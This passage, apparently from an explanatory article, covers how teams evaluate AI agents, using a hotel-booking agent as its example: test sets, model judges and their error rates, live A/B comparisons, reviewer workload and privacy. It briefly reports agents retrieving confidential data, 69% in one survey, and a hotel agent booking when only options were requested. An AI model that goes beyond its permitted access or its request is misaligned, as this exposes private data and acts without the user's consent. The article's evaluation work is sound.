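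Teams can fix many failures without adding a permanent test. If an agent writes long confirmations because nobody asked for short ones, the team can change the agent's instructions. Permanent tests are more useful for failures that return after a fix. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small test to detect. It also recommends testing cases where the agent should not show the desired behavior. An agent tested only on whether it asks about missing details, for example, may learn to ask about everything.

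Teams need to run each task several times because an agent's results vary between attempts. An agent that books a trip correctly 90% of the time gets three in a row right only about 73% of the time (0.9³), so an employee who travels often will notice the errors.

A few passing and failing examples may be enough to test a rule that code can check, such as the $220 cap. For a model judge, *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples of each kind of failure, with nearly half kept for a final test. The team should measure separately what share of faulty runs the judge catches and what share of sound runs it passes. If the final test has 40 faulty runs and the judge catches 85% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points.

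Simple checks sometimes catch errors that judges miss. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared judges on τ²-bench with a check on actions that change data, such as payments. For each type of request, the evaluator decides in advance whether the agent should make such a change, then looks in the log to see whether it did. Judges at the level of GPT-4.1 missed most of the errors this check caught. A stronger judge missed more than half of them when it wasn't given the company's policy, and was too strict when it was. The check would flag the hotel agent for making a booking when the employee had asked only for options.

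Two pieces of Husain and Shankar's advice suit factual requirements better than matters of taste. They prefer pass-or-fail labels to five-point scales, because people can hide their uncertainty in the middle of a scale. They also advise most companies to let one expert decide what counts as good. This makes the labels consistent, but one travel manager can't decide matters of taste for everyone. On those questions, the team could add the "either is defensible" label or use the traveller's own rating.

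### Comparing versions on live traffic

Stored tests can show that a new version still handles known problems, but not how people will respond to it. To find that out, a team can randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results. Without random assignment, a change in ratings might come from a busier season or a new group of travellers.

Starting with 1% of traffic limits the damage a bad version can do, but it produces little evidence. If the hotel agent handled 100,000 trips, 1% would be 1,000, with about 50 ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the average would have a margin of error of about a third of a star, which is small enough to detect a severe drop in ratings but not a slight one.

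A team would need about 565 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 stars. At a 5% response rate, that means about 11,300 trips per version. Code can check the dates and price of every booking, so distinguishing a version that is 90% correct from one that is 93% correct would take only about 1,350 trips per version. A team may therefore know that a new version makes fewer mistakes long before it knows whether people like it more. Predicting the missing ratings, as PULSE does, would save few trips unless the predictions were much better than they are now.

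Model judges are a poor substitute for trusted labels when two versions of an agent perform similarly. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's errors can change between versions, even when the judge stays the same. It recommends checking the comparison against trusted labels and using judges to decide which runs to check. The evidence comes from public benchmarks, and human reviewers hadn't yet scored the 489 cases set aside for them.

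*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* suggests saving reviewers' time by running its check on each new version and showing people only the results that changed. This works well for finding new faults but misses any fault that both versions share, so the team still needs to review a random sample.

Teams repeat the cycle when the model, the instructions or the users change. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 new runs in each review, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 runs a week between reviews. Once an agent passes all the existing tests, they can detect a decline but not an improvement, so Anthropic keeps them as a safeguard and adds harder ones.

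### Reviewers' time, privacy and small teams

Reading outputs takes most of the effort. Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on their projects on error analysis and evaluation. They recommend that a small team spend at least half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each major change, or about 36 to 90 seconds per output. That may be enough for short replies, but people in the last of the browser-agent studies took nearly four minutes to judge each answer. At that pace, reviewing 100 hotel runs would take almost seven hours, and labelling 150 examples for one judge would take ten hours.

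Examples of rare failures take even longer to collect. If the agent invents a claim in 2% of runs, a reviewer would have to read about 2,500 random runs to find 50 examples. A targeted search is quicker, but it may find mostly obvious cases and so overstate the judge's accuracy.

A company whose agent books 50 trips a month should probably not build a judge. One person could read every run in a little over three hours, and code could check the dates, price and policy. At a 5% response rate, the company would get two or three ratings a month, too few for a live comparison, but someone could ask all 50 travellers how the stay went. A judge becomes worthwhile when there are too many runs to read and a failure that code can't detect keeps recurring.

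Reviewers may also see things they shouldn't. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Nubank masks names and financial details in the conversations it uses for evaluation, limits who can read them and for how long, and has contracts that stop outside model companies from training on them. Automatic masking can miss details, so *AI Evals* recommends first looking for customers who agree to share their runs, or experts who already have permission to read them. It recommends invented conversations only as a last resort, because they provide little evidence of how real people use the product.

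### How well tested these routines are

Parts of the cycle have good support. Randomized live trials are a standard way to compare two versions, and studies such as *GAUGE* and Mohammadi's show why a team should test a judge before trusting it. There is much less evidence about the cycle as a whole. Husain and Shankar describe their guide as opinions about what works in most cases, and Anthropic draws on its own and its customers' experience. The surveys show which methods are common but don't establish whether they prevent failures.

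Gupta and colleagues conclude that better evaluation leads to faster improvement, but Nubank's trials only compared versions of an agent. No second team built the same agent without the judges for comparison. Later versions of the card-delivery agent could also replace a card, which the original couldn't, and that alone might explain much of the gain in satisfaction.

Experienced practitioners disagree about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends writing tests for an ability before the agent has it, so that the team has to define success. *AI Evals* generally advises against this because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, but it makes an exception for requirements that are clear from the start. Under either approach, the hotel team could add the $220 check on the first day. The approaches differ on whether the team should also write tests for the agent's questions and tone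 before reading any runs. Neither source cites a trial comparing the two approaches.
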